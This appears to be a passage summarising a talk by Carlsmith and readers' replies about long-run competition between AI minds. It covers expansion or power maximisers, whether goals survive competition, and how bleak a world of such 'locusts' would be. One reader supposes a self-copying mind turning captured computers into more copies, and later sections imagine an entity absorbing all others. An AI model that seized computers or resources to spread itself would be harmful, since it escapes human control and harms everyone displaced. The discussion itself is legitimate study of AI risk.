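Several readers of the talk were unconvinced. One pointed out that companies have reputations and keep agreements, but a world of only companies would be dead. Another thought that a mind able to copy itself could turn captured computers into more copies, without needing allies.

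The plankton are weak evidence that other goals would survive. They show that competition can produce many ways of spreading, but plankton presumably have no goal besides spreading. A thousand kinds of expansion maximiser, each suited to a different kind of star, would be just as diverse and still want only to spread. A love of music would survive only if it helped the agent compete, or at least didn't hold the agent back much.

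### Could competition stop shaping goals?

Some writers on AI expect competition to stop affecting which goals survive once minds can make successors that reliably share their goals. Those minds could all use the same winning strategy and differ only in what they do with the resources they gain. A mind that controlled a third of all resources at that point might then keep about a third, whatever its goal.

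Others reply that checking that a goal stays stable will always take some effort, so less careful minds will grow faster. Exact copies need much less checking than new designs, so competition would probably favour careless minds more while technology was still improving than after everyone had settled on the best designs.

### How bleak would a locust world be?

Carlsmith is unsure how bad a world of locusts would be. If they had to be highly intelligent to overcome resistance, they would keep learning and inventing things. If consciousness comes with being an intelligent agent that can model itself, their world might contain a lot of it. The locusts might also vary as much as the species in an ecosystem, which would make their world less monotonous than a galaxy of paperclips.

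He is more doubtful about other goods. Locusts might cooperate when useful, but they would have no reason to be kind to anyone too weak to help them. Useful things are sometimes beautiful, but he does not find missiles, for example, especially beautiful. During questions, he regretted the name "locusts" because it makes these beings sound like pests. He suggested "power maximisers" instead.

Even so, he thinks such a world could easily be terrible, and that the best futures would probably require some limits on this kind of competition. But he also worries that an authority strong enough to stop anyone from creating a locust could become a tyranny or end learning and exploration.

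### When nothing is left to absorb

If one expansion maximiser did win, what it did next would depend on its exact goal. If the goal was to have absorbed everything within reach, it would have no reason to do anything more once it had done so. If the goal was for everything to *remain* absorbed, it would have to repair what it held, watch for newcomers and prevent its own copies from fighting over the matter it had absorbed.

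An entity that wanted to *continue* absorbing others would have a reason to leave some alone. Suppose 1,000 hosts remain, and their number grows by 5% a year. If the entity absorbs them all now, it gets 1,000 and none are left. If it absorbs only the 50 new ones each year, it will have absorbed 1,000 after 20 years and can keep going. But it would take them all at once if it discounted the future by more than 5% a year, because 50 hosts a year would then be worth less than 1,000 now.

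The entity could also create new hosts, for example by releasing a mining robot every morning and absorbing it again every evening. This would serve its goal if it cares about the number of absorptions. If only independent minds count, the entity would have to let the robots develop aims of their own, and perhaps protect them while they did. Waiting longer would make the robots more likely to be able to resist.
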